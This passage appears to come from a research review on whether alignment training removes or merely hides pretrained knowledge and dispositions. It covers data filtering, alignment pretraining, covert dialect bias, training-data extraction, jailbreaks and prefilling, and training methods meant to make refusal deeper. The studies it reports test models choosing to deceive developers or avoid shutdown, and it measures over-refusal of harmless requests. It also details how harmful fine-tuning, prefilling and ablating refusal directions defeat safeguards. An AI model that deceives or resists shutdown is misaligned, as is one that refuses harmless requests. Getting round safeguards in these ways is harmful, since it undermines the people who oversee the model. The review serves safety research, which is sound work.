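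The filter first searched every document for listed terms. The stricter version removed any document with at least two of these terms, which came to 8.42% of the main pretraining documents. A looser version passed the flagged documents from the last phase of pretraining to a small classifier and kept those it classified as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues replaced what they removed, so every model trained on 550 billion tokens.

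The comparison model was the unfiltered one with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous text. At first, the two approaches looked about equally good. Circuit breaking suppressed dangerous knowledge slightly better on multiple-choice questions, while filtering did so slightly better when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On that second test, the filtered models scored no better than chance.

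When O'Brien and colleagues trained both sets of models further on ordinary encyclopedia text, the circuit-broken models quickly regained their knowledge of the biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The text therefore did not teach the answers, and the circuit-broken models must have had the knowledge all along. This is the clearest demonstration that training after pretraining can hide knowledge without erasing it.

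The filtered models still scored low after 10,000 steps of direct training on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining had failed within a few hundred steps. O'Brien and colleagues put the improvement in resistance to such training at more than tenfold.

That resistance has limits. The 305 million tokens are only about 0.06% of what the models saw in pretraining. If the removed documents were of average length, the strict filter removed about 42 billion tokens, nearly 140 times as many, so it is not surprising that a short training run fails to make up for them. The researchers say that 10,000 steps is not a large amount in absolute terms, and they think the difficulty of collecting good training data may be the greater obstacle.

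Filtering caused no noticeable loss on tests of common sense, reading, or general knowledge outside biology, so the slow learning is unlikely to be due to weaker general ability. But none of the models had been through instruction tuning, and all were well behind the best models of their size. Circuit breaking also differs from the alignment training that most assistants receive, because it is a special technique for suppressing knowledge.

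### Pretraining on text about aligned AI

Facts about biology come from a fairly small set of documents. Dispositions may depend on pretraining differently. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, studied how a model expects an AI assistant to behave. They pretrained four models of the same size as O'Brien's and varied only the text about AI:

- one model saw the ordinary mixture of text;
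- one saw a filtered mixture with most discussion of AI removed;
- two saw the ordinary mixture plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems facing difficult choices behaved either badly or well.

Each test question described a situation in which an AI could, for example, avoid being shut down or deceive its developers, and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

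| Pretraining text | Situations covered by the documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Tice and colleagues then put all four models through the same alignment training, with about 2 million example conversations followed by DPO. A difference created in pretraining remained afterward. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with ordinary pretraining still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included text about aligned AI.

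This is good evidence that a disposition can survive alignment training, but the training was not a demanding test. Its safety examples were mostly about harmful requests from users, while the questions were about deception and seeking power. Alignment training that covered those situations might have closed more of the gap. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which Tice and colleagues used to check their questions, chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time when given the same instruction.

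Other results from the same models are evidence against survival. Alignment training removed most of the differences in personality scores for traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. The model pretrained on extra text about misaligned AI behaved worse than the one with ordinary pretraining before alignment training, but better afterward. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with a clearer picture of bad behavior may be easier to train away from it.

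Tice and colleagues also used the models to test elasticity. They trained the finished assistants on a further 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and programming conversations. If assistants drift back toward their pretrained behavior, the ordinary model should have moved from its aligned rate toward its higher base rate. Instead, all four models stayed near the levels they had reached after alignment training. The result covers one kind of behavior and one kind of new data, but it contradicts the idea that any further training pulls a model back toward its pretrained behavior.

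The timing of the documents is also a problem for the theory. In another version, Tice and colleagues added the documents about aligned AI only in the last billion tokens before alignment training, and used about a tenth as many tokens of them. After alignment training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on such documents throughout. If influence depended on the amount of data, the difference should be much larger.

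These models are less closely matched in capability than O'Brien's. Across seven benchmarks, the ordinary assistant averaged 0.49, and the one that had read about aligned AI throughout pretraining averaged 0.45. On elementary science questions, they scored 0.85 and 0.74. Lower ability probably doesn't explain the better behavior, because a model that didn't understand the questions would choose the misaligned action about half the time. Still, Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one training run for each kind of pretraining, so they can't say how much the scores would vary by chance.

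All four assistants became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and no kind of pretraining consistently protected them.

The order of pretraining data can also leave differences that are hidden in a model's ordinary responses. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models trained on aligned and misaligned text on different schedules. After the same fine-tuning, the models' free responses contained almost equally little misaligned content. But prompts designed to elicit such content produced more of it in models trained on a steady balance of the two kinds of text than in models trained on a rising share of misaligned text.

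### Safety reflections during pretraining

*Beyond Safe Data*, which reported that safety reflections made a base model harder to attack, also tested how long the effect lasts. Its researchers split the pretraining text into passages of about 100 words and followed each with a small safety classifier's short verdict, which labeled the passage safe or named the kind of harm. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of this text and kept the same format in fine-tuning, so the finished assistants generated verdicts on their own answers as they wrote.

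The most useful comparison is between an assistant that learned to make these safety judgments only during fine-tuning and one that also practiced them in pretraining. The one with pretraining practice caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the other, although slightly more of its warnings were false alarms. Both remained safe after further training on harmless data. When trained on harmful examples, the assistant without pretraining practice soon stopped making the judgments, while the other mostly kept making them. *Beyond Safe Data* found that models with pretraining practice resisted attacks better at every size tested, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters.

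The more robust assistant was trained on the reflections earlier, and on far more of them. The experiment therefore can't show whether the reflections need to be in pretraining or whether the same amount of training on them afterward would work as well.

The protection also depended on the developer controlling later training and how each response began. In the main tests, the developer mixed a few of the original safety examples into any new training data and started each response with a cue for reflection. The model then answered none of the harmful test requests after harmless training and 7% after harmful training. Two other models, one with ordinary pretraining and one with filtered and rewritten pretraining text, exceeded 75% after harmful training even with original examples mixed in. Without the two measures, the first model's rates rose to about 21% after harmless training and 80%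 after harmful training, so reflection during pretraining gave little protection against deliberate retraining once the developer lost control.

### What filtering cannot do

Filtering the training data keeps a model from learning certain facts, but the model can still use those facts when they appear in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer. The filtered models did well, scoring about the same as the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking worked better in this test because it interfered with the models' use of the passages. Combining it with filtering covered more cases than either method alone, but no combination withstood both further training and supplied passages.

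A model can also infer what the filter removed. *Beyond Safe Data* shows this with small models in an invented world of drugs and their effects. Statements that started from a drug and named its effect counted as safe, even when the effect was harmful, because patients need to know about side effects. Statements that started from a harmful effect and named a drug to produce it counted as unsafe.

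Even with every unsafe statement removed, the models could still answer unsafe questions by reversing the safe statements. They answered 43% of the unsafe questions after being fine-tuned to refuse and then trained further on harmless data. When the unsafe statements were rewritten as warnings instead, the rate was 62%. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought the rate close to zero, but accuracy on ordinary medical questions fell from 73% to 54%. With safety reflections, the models answered 2% of the unsafe questions and had 75% accuracy on the ordinary ones, although unsafe cases are much easier to label in a world with such simple rules than in real text.

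Filtering works less well on dispositions than on facts. O'Brien and colleagues examined another group's models, which were pretrained on text without toxic material, and found that they did not consistently resist later harmful training better than models trained on unfiltered text. The researchers suspect that precise facts come from a few documents, so a filter can remove them, while toxicity or willingness to help with harmful requests can emerge from text that contains no example of either. The experiment by Tice and colleagues supports this, since removing most discussion of AI reduced misaligned choices much less than adding examples of good behavior did.

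For the same reason, a model that never learned a disposition is much harder to build than one that never learned a fact. The filtered biology models provide a nearly clean control for studying whether knowledge survives. Researchers can also compare models whose pretraining text contained more or less rudeness, flattery or compliance with harmful requests, but they can't be sure that any of those models started without the behavior.

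## Evidence from deployed assistants

Retraining and filtering experiments need models that researchers can train, copy and compare, which is rarely possible with commercial assistants. Outsiders usually lack the matching base model, the record of what the developer trained the assistant on, and the assistant's weights and activations. They see only the assistant's text and sometimes the probabilities of a few tokens. The developer may also have added hidden instructions and filters that affect this output.

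Odd behavior in an assistant is therefore easier to find than to explain. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, found that GPT-5.5 and other deployed models treat matching left- and right-wing topics unevenly, but the cause could be pretraining text, raters' preferences or safety rules. Some assistants also give the stock answer to a famous riddle when the detail that made it correct has been changed. Either memorized web text or riddles in the fine-tuning data would explain this. Tam could compare partisan writing before and after alignment only because the base version of Llama 3.1 is public. Zhang and colleagues tried verbalized sampling on commercial assistants, but needed an open model to measure how much of a base model's diversity the method recovered.

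Deployed assistants are still worth studying, because they have usually had far more alignment training than the models that academic researchers train themselves.

### Judgments about race and dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared what models associate with Black people when a prompt names their race and when only the dialect suggests it. They adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners judge speakers of two dialects. They mainly used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a translation into standard American English, along with 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect.

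They put each tweet into an unfinished sentence about its writer and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" as the next word. For the paired tweets, the score of an adjective x is

q(x) = average of log [ P(x | African American English) / P(x | standard English) ]

A score of 0.2 means the dialect makes the adjective about 22% more probable. The prompts used to measure overt associations named the race instead of including a tweet.

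Ten of the twelve models in the study were versions of GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, older models without human-feedback training. The other two, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had been through RLHF and showed the sharpest contrast between overt associations with African Americans and associations with African American English. Their strongest overt associations were all positive, such as "brilliant", while their strongest associations with the dialect were all negative, such as "lazy". Experiments with other dialects and with garbled text indicated that a general bias against nonstandard English could not explain the results.

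The dialect also affected decisions. In hypothetical trials where a defendant's statement was the only evidence, the models on average chose conviction for 68.7% of statements in African American English and 62.1% of those in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

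Hofmann and colleagues estimated the effect of human feedback by comparing GPT-3.5 with GPT-3, which was trained without it. Favorability in the table runs from −2 to 2. Stereotype strength is a model's average score for stereotypes recorded among American students in 1933 minus its average score for other adjectives.

| Measure | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Favorability, race named | 0.22 | 1.05 |
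| Favorability, dialect only | −1.15 | −1.03 |
| Stereotype strength, race named | 0.14 | −0.12 |
| Stereotype strength, dialect only | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Both overt measures improved significantly, but neither covert measure changed significantly. Each figure is based on only nine prompts, so the test could have missed a moderate change. Rough 95% intervals, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, rule out a fall of more than about a sixth in covert stereotype strength. They do not rule out a rise of about 0.55 in covert favorability, which would be two-thirds of the overt improvement.

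The comparison between davinci and text-davinci-003 is also as inexact as Janus's. OpenAI probably did not make text-davinci-003 from davinci either, so human feedback may not be the only difference between them.

Hofmann and colleagues conclude that human feedback hides racism that remains at a deeper level. They also point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat the two dialects equally. If that is why covert bias survives, then alignment training never targeted it, let alone suppressed it. This would show that training against open prejudice does not automatically extend to judgments based on dialect.

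### A controlled test on Llama 3

In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) compared the Llama 3 8B base model with versions trained using three preference-tuning methods (DPO, ORPO and RLOO), mostly on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. The base model associated both very favorable and very unfavorable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. None of the three methods changed that pattern much, though associations with named racial groups shifted more.

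The size of the contrast depends on the test. With paired tweets, DPO raised the trait scores by an average of 0.175, with a standard deviation of only 0.031, so the differences among traits stayed about the same. In the overt test, where prompts named a race, the average change was −0.365 and the standard deviation was 0.232, so the differences among traits changed too. But with unpaired tweets the standard deviation was 0.201, almost as large as in the overt test. When supervised fine-tuning came before DPO, neither the overt associations nor those measured with tweets changed much. An earlier workshop abstract for *Aligning to What?* reported no such contrast and concluded that preference tuning mostly worsened both kinds of bias or left them about the same.

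Barnhart and colleagues trained only small add-ons to the model, usually for a single pass through data that was not about dialect. They also tested Llama 3 Instruct, Meta's own aligned version, which had been through much more training. When tested with paired tweets, it had perhaps the flattest pattern of all, meaning that the dialect made less difference to whether the model favored good, bad or neutral traits. Most traits had become more associated with standard English, which the researchers regard as a new bias. The flattening is still evidence against the pattern's survival, because full-scale alignment training seems to have weakened what lighter training left in place. But the pattern is a curve fitted to many traits, so individual stereotypes may remain.

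### Newer assistants

The split between race and dialect persists in more recent models. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, asked 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, yes-or-no questions about short texts. In one experiment, where the texts differed only in dialect, the models labeled the writer hireable 30.5 percentage points less often on average when the text was in African American English. All 19 did so less often, and 16 also rated the writer as less intelligent. The largest gap, 77 points, was for professional tone, but that partly reflects conventions about formal writing and does not necessarily reflect a judgment of the writer.

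In the other experiment, the texts differed only in a person's name. All 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3.1 points on average. Törnberg suggests that developers overcorrected for the kind of discrimination that auditors check most often. The correction was narrow, since 18 of the 19 models also rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg tested no base models, so the experiments don't show how much alignment training changed the assistants' behavior.

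Aligned models do not always hide a prejudice when a prompt makes the group explicit. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three aligned models rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on twelve traits. For two of the models, labeling the dialects increased the bias when the prompt showed both versions together. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, found that nine open models and GPT-5 Mini also judged dialect writers more negatively when the prompt named the dialect than when it only showed a sample. The prompts in both studies named dialects, whereas the GPT-3.5 comparison named a race. Alignment training may have softened what models say about race but done little to change the views they openly state about dialects.

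If covert bias survives only because nobody trains against it, direct training should remove it. Kondapally and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to give the dialect version of each tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model then rated tweets one at a time, the gap between the two versions' scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. Results were also mixed when it rated tweets in pairs. This small intervention did not remove the bias, but a larger one might.

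Measurements based on token probabilities need particular care. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten open models on adjectives relevant to housing, such as "reliable" and "messy". As a baseline, they replaced the dialect samples with trivial facts, such as whether a person likes red or blue. Dialect had only 1.03 to 1.51 times the effect of the trivial facts. The probabilities of opposite adjectives sometimes rose together, as with "loud" and "quiet" for Nigerian Pidgin, which no coherent stereotype would produce. The adjectives that rose were more informative, because they were similar across models. The study included both base and instruction-tuned models but did not compare the two groups.

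### Memorized text

A long recited passage is easier to trace to training data than an opinion, because a model is very unlikely to produce such a passage by chance. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, got ChatGPT to output training data at 150 times its normal rate. They concluded that the alignment techniques of the time did not eliminate memorization. Because the comparison is with ChatGPT's own normal rate, it shows how much ordinary use understates what the model had memorized, but not whether alignment training had removed some of what the base model could recite.

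Later assistants also reproduce memorized text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on books still in copyright. The paper includes nearly word-for-word passages of *The Hobbit* produced by Gemini and of *The Catcher in the Rye* produced by Grok.

A model needs a precise memory of a book to recite such passages. If it samples from its probabilities, it must give each correct token a probability of about 95.5% on average to have even a 1% chance of reciting a particular 100-token passage. The required average is lower if the sampling settings favor the most probable token. For these passages, alignment training must have left a long series of next-token predictions almost unchanged, at least once the recitation had begun.

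*Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) shows that open models also recite examples from their alignment training, so recited text does not always come from pretraining. A page from a famous novel almost certainly does, but a recited question and answer could come from either stage. Recitation also shows what content a model has stored but provides little evidence about its dispositions.

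### Jailbreaks and prefilling

Jailbreaks, inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, still elicit behavior that alignment training suppresses. This alone does not show that the behavior comes from the base model. Much of what makes a harmful answer useful, such as following the request closely and explaining the steps clearly, may come from alignment training. Base models also refuse some harmful requests, so an assistant that complies could be doing something its base model would not have done. The wording of the jailbreak also affects the response.

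In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that two open aligned models refused more often when a user claimed to be Black than when the request was in African American English. This suggests that the models' refusals depend partly on explicit mentions of identity. The study did not include the base models, so it does not show how they would have responded.

Prefilling shows more clearly what a model does after the opening words of its response, but developers decide whether users can do it. Anthropic ended support for prefilling in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, because, according to its developer documentation, newer models follow instructions well enough to make most uses of it unnecessary. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat Qi and colleagues' prefilling experiment on that model through Anthropic's ordinary interface, although they still can on open models.

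### How far to rely on alignment training

Anthropic's 2026 risk report judged that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In October 2026, the evaluation group METR published a review of that section of the report. METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but it attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. It did not think the report's evidence was good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence.

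The review concerns how much a safety case can rely on alignment training. It did not test whether base-model behaviors persist. Misaligned behavior could come from pretraining or from alignment training itself, and a model with limited capabilities could pose little risk in either case.

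## Training methods meant to reach deeper

Ordinary safety training changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response and often leaves refusal dependent on very few internal components. Several groups have tried to avoid these weaknesses by training models differently. Their results help show whether shallow effects are inevitable or come from the examples and rewards developers usually choose.

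"Deeper" training can mean three things here. It can affect later parts of a response, so that a model stops even after it has begun a harmful answer. It can build redundancy, so that the model still refuses when one internal mechanism fails. Or it can erase the model's ability to produce the harmful answer. Achieving one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a model that stops partway through a harmful answer may depend on a single internal direction to do so, and a model with several independent ways to refuse may still contain all the knowledge needed to answer.

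### Recovery examples

In ordinary safety examples, the refusal begins with the first word, so training on them can leave the model's behavior after the first token unchanged. Qi and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which training lowers the probability of a harmful answer's first token to zero but leaves the rest of the answer certain once that token appears. The whole answer then has a probability of zero, but the model would still complete it if given the first token.

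Qi and colleagues cover this missing case with recovery examples, in which a harmful request is followed by the beginning of a harmful answer and then a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests. Half of the time the refusal came immediately, and otherwise it followed 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also trained the model on its own earlier answers to ordinary requests, to keep its other behavior the same.

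After the training, the KL divergence from the base model was much higher at late tokens of harmful answers. A model that produced nonsense would also diverge, so the model's responses are better evidence of safety. When the researchers started a response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the training reduced the share of harmful continuations from 42.1% to 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the share fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. The training seemed to reduce the model's usefulness only slightly, as its answers beat those of text-davinci-003 in 49.5% of comparisons, down from 51.8%.

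A few hundred unusual examples were thus enough to extend the effect of safety training well into a response, so generating text token by token doesn't force that effect to be shallow. But the side effects were much worse when Coalson and Hong (2026) tested recovery examples on five models as a comparison for their own method in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*. The table shows the average success rate of six kinds of jailbreak, the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that each model answered, and its MT-Bench score for conversation.

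| Model | Jailbreak success, before → after | Harmless requests answered, before → after | Conversation score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

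Gemma 2 9B barely changed, while the other four became safer but worse at conversation, and three of them refused most of the harmless requests. Coalson and Hong used published models or the recommended training settings, so settings chosen for each model might have had milder side effects. The share of harmless requests answered was also measured on only 50 prompts.

Recovery examples gave less protection against retraining. After further training on harmful examples, the original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful responses to 88.9% of test requests, compared with 55.2% for the version trained with recovery examples. After harmless training on summaries of conversations, the figures were 23.4% and 2.1%. However, the original model's figure was only 3.8% when Qi and colleagues raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps of the harmless training. Much of the safety loss from harmless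 data may therefore come from a few large early updates, which a developer can avoid without making the model's safety deeper.

### Protecting the first tokens

Qi and colleagues also tried to protect the shallow effect instead of extending it. They changed the objective for further training so that the probabilities of early tokens could not move far. Let p_aligned be the probability that the aligned model gave a training token before the new training, and p_new the probability it gives now. The objective multiplies that token's contribution to the gradient by

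weight = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_aligned)^β)

where a larger β means a tighter limit. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. If training has made a token ten times as probable, the weight is about 0.89 with β at 0.1 but only 0.02 with β at 2. The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

In three tests of harmful retraining, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful responses to between 79.5% and 90.9%. With the constraint, the rates were between 4.6% and 10.9%. The constrained model could still learn most harmless tasks. It scored 50.1 on summarization, compared with 51.7 after ordinary fine-tuning, though its accuracy in grade-school mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%.

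It mattered where the constraint was applied. A weak limit on every token left the harmful rate at 86.2% after training on harmful examples. A strong limit on every token reduced it to 0.5%, but the model then learned almost no mathematics (2.1% accuracy). The best version also needed the gradual start, without which the harmful rate was 29.1%.

These results show that safety can be shallow without being fragile, since the changes that matter can lie in the first few tokens and still last through further training if whoever runs that training uses the constraint. A company that lets customers fine-tune its models could impose it, but anyone with a copy of the weights could leave it out. The constraint achieves none of the three kinds of depth, because it preserves an existing effect without extending it, duplicating it or removing any ability. Adding the constraint to the model trained on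 recovery examples brought no consistent further benefit.

### Recovery from any point

Recovery examples teach a model to abandon an answer that is harmful from the first token. Lyu and colleagues argued in June 2026 that this training is incomplete, because a response can also turn harmful after a safe start. In their tests, when a short harmful passage interrupted a refusal many tokens in, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B usually went on to produce harmful text.

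Their training method therefore interrupts refusals at random points with 50 tokens of a harmful answer. For each request, it compares several interruptions and selects the one after which the model most favors continuing the harmful answer over refusing. The score is the average log-probability per token of the harmful continuation minus that of the most probable of four short refusals. The method then trains the model to return to the original refusal from that point, and also trains it on ordinary instructions.

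Lyu and colleagues compared this method with further training on plain refusals and with training on a version of Qi and colleagues' recovery examples. The table shows the share of Llama-2-7B-Chat's continuations that were harmful, by the position and length of the harmful text.

| Further training | At the start, 25 tokens | At the start, 100 tokens | Inside a refusal, 25 tokens | Inside a refusal, 100 tokens |
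|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Recovery examples | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Recovery from any point | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

Recovery examples transferred considerably to interruptions inside a refusal, lowering the rate from 76.6% to 18.4%, though Lyu and colleagues call the transfer poor. Training on interruptions still worked far better there, as it did on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Results were mixed with harmful text at the start. On Llama 3.1 8B, training on interruptions did better than recovery examples when that text was 100 tokens long (23.1% against 29.0%), but on Gemma 2 9B it did worse at every length (13.8% against 7.1% at 25 tokens).

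Both methods also did worse as the harmful text grew longer than the 50 tokens used in training, so what the models learned depended partly on the length of the training examples. Qi and colleagues had used harmful openings of varying length, up to 100 tokens, and that approach might have done better in the longest tests.

A model's alignment can therefore be deep along one path and shallow along another. A KL profile measured on harmful answers would not show how the model behaves after an interrupted refusal. Lyu and colleagues' method extends the effect of training to more of these paths. It also reduced the success rate of one common kind of jailbreak from 34.5% to 2.5%, but it was compared only with the original model, so we don't know whether recovery examples would have worked as well. All of these tests use harmful requests, so they don't show whether the training makes the model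 less useful for ordinary tasks, and none involves later retraining.

### Training the reasoning as well as the answer

Models that write out long reasoning can include harmful details in that reasoning and then refuse in the final answer. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that trains both the reasoning and the answer. After a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, it uses reinforcement learning with four rewards. A grading model checks whether the reasoning assesses the risk, whether the reasoning and answer are free of harmful content, whether the two agree, and whether the answer offers safe help.

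Results on the BSA benchmark, which scores a model's reasoning about risk separately from the safety of its answer, show why separate rewards may matter. Sun and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model with the algorithm PPO and a single reward for safe responses. Its rate of safe answers rose from 85.1% to 98.3%, but its reasoning score fell from 38.4% to 12.3%. With the four rewards, the same starting model reached 99.8% for answers and 76.3% for reasoning. Much of the gap between the two runs could come from other differences in training, since another algorithm with the single reward left the reasoning score at 40.9%.

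The method also raised the reasoning score of the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 from 38.0% to 73.0%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gave safe answers 95.8% of the time but scored only 30.6% on reasoning. A model can thus learn to give safe answers much more easily than it can learn to explain the danger.

These scores are evidence of effects well beyond the opening words, but they measure text quality, not how far each token's probability moved. Sun and colleagues also started from reasoning models that had already undergone considerable training, so the gains are not measured against a base model.

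While training for safety, the researchers also trained the model on mathematics and programming to protect its other skills. When a safety update conflicts with the update for these tasks, the method removes the conflicting part of the safety update. For example, suppose a model has two weights, the mathematics update is (1, 0), and the safety update is (−1, 2). The corrected safety update is (0, 2), which no longer pushes the first weight in the opposite direction from mathematics. This protection is exact only for very small steps. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on five general tests fell slightly, from 65.5% to 64.8%, but its score on one programming test fell from 39.8% to 33.7%.

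The larger drawback was unnecessary refusals. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused 4.7% of harmless requests, and the version with the best safety scores refused 47.7%. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced that rate to 22.3%, while average safety on two sets of harmful requests fell from 99.0% to 96.1%. The main safety tests varied only the request, so they do not show whether the model would recover if its reasoning began badly, or how safe it would remain after harmful retraining.

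### Putting a decision at the start

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the influence of early tokens instead of trying to reduce it. The model first writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then the reply. In the simpler version of the reinforcement learning, the reward depends on whether the decision fits the conversation, which is already known to be harmful or harmless. The training conversations include some in which a harmful request emerges over several messages.

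On five sets of such conversations, the original Llama 3.1 8B model replied safely 59.9% of the time. Instructions to use the new format raised this to 66.3%, and training raised it to 90.4%. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 46.1%, 71.8% and 93.4%. In a version where another model judged the replies, removing the decision from the format reduced safety on every set, while removing the assessment did much less harm.

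Ma and colleagues report that training changed the model's token probabilities throughout the assessment and most strongly near the decision, with the effect fading afterward. This evidence is weaker than it appears because they measured the changes on the original model's answers, which contained no assessment or decision. The decision point they marked is only where the decision usually falls in the trained model's own responses.

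Their interventions are more informative. When they replaced the decision with "refuse", even the untrained models replied safely every time. When they replaced it with "comply", the untrained models mostly became unsafe, but the trained ones remained much safer. The decision therefore strongly affects the reply, and training also changed how the model replies after a wrong decision.

These findings suggest that greater token depth, meaning an effect that extends further into a response, is not always better. Depth measures how far the changes reach, not how much each one affects the rest of the response. If a decision made in a few tokens reliably determines what follows, a model can become much safer with little direct change to its later predictions. A model can also differ from its base model at every token just because its writing style has changed, without being any safer.

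Depth matters more when someone other than the model can write part of the response. Adding a few tokens of a harmful answer after a decision to refuse removed most of the untrained models' safety. The trained Llama model resisted for longer, but the trained Qwen3 model did only slightly better than its untrained version. Ma and colleagues designed the method for services where users control only their own messages, so it does not cover open models or interfaces that allow prefilling.

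The method also led to more unnecessary refusals. On two sets of harmless requests, Llama's refusal rate rose from 10.0% to 20.4% and from 30.0% to 54.4%, and Qwen3's rose from 7.2% to 26.4% and from 15.6% to 56.8%. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, but those tests skipped the chat format and the assessment step, so they could not detect any harm from that step. The attacks followed fixed scripts, and Ma and colleagues leave defending against attackers who adapt as an open problem.

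### Several ways to refuse

A model can refuse throughout a response and still depend on one internal mechanism to do so. Earlier work found that refusal often involves several directions in a model's activations, but Coalson and Hong show that the directions do not back each other up. In the four ordinary aligned models they examined, removing one direction sharply increased harmful answers. They call such models "fail-open" because a partial failure leads to compliance.

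Fail-Closed Alignment trains the model to keep refusing harmful requests even when a direction that controls refusal is removed from its activations. It finds one such direction, removes it and trains the model to refuse without it. Then it finds another direction and trains the model with both removed, continuing for ten rounds. On harmless requests, the training leaves the activations alone and penalizes KL divergence from the original model.

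In the main test of redundancy, on Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong removed the ten directions one after another. Harmful answers rose from 0% to only 1% with all ten gone. They also trained a comparison model with only the newest direction removed in each round. This model learned several directions that could cause refusal, but removing them all raised its harmful answers to 97%. Several refusal mechanisms may therefore all fail together unless training forces each to work without the others.

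The experiment does not establish that the model has ten independent refusal mechanisms. When Coalson and Hong added each direction to the activations on harmless requests, only three reduced the share of requests answered to below 10%. The last five directions were almost inactive on harmful requests. The model still refuses after all ten are removed, so something else must also produce refusals, and the researchers suggest a mechanism that a search for single directions cannot find. The model was also trained to refuse with exactly these ten directions removed, so removing a new direction found in the finished model would be a harder test.

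Across the five models, average jailbreak success fell from 28.4% to 1.6%, compared with 11.1% for recovery examples. Another method, which disturbs activations during training but does not build separate refusal directions, reached 2.1%. The difference between 1.6% and 2.1% is small enough to be due to chance, so redundancy may be only one of several ways to get this protection.

This method reduced usefulness less than recovery examples did. The average conversation score fell from 6.6 to 6.3, and the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding requests that the model answered fell from 92.4% to 79.6%. The training data included 200 other prompts from the same collection, which may have helped. Coalson and Hong did not test models that write out their reasoning, where refusal may work differently.

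### Whether the ability remains

These methods reward refusal, recovery or a correct judgment of risk. None of them trains a model to forget how to produce a harmful answer, so that ability can stay the same while the rewarded behaviors improve.

Some of the results show directly that the knowledge needed for harmful answers remained. After retraining on examples of harmful answers, the model trained on recovery examples gave harmful responses to more than half of the test requests. The retraining could have taught the model some of what it wrote, but it probably mainly changed the model's willingness to answer. Coalson and Hong's comparison model provides clearer evidence. It went through ten rounds of training to refuse, yet answered nearly every harmful request once they removed its refusal directions. Removing directions adds no knowledge, so the refusal training had not erased the knowledge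 those answers required.

The fully trained version of that model is harder to interpret because it still refused after all ten directions were removed, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. The comparison model was trained similarly, which suggests that the fully trained version could have. Testing for erasure would require getting past the remaining refusals and then comparing the model with one that never learned the material, such as a model pretrained on filtered data.
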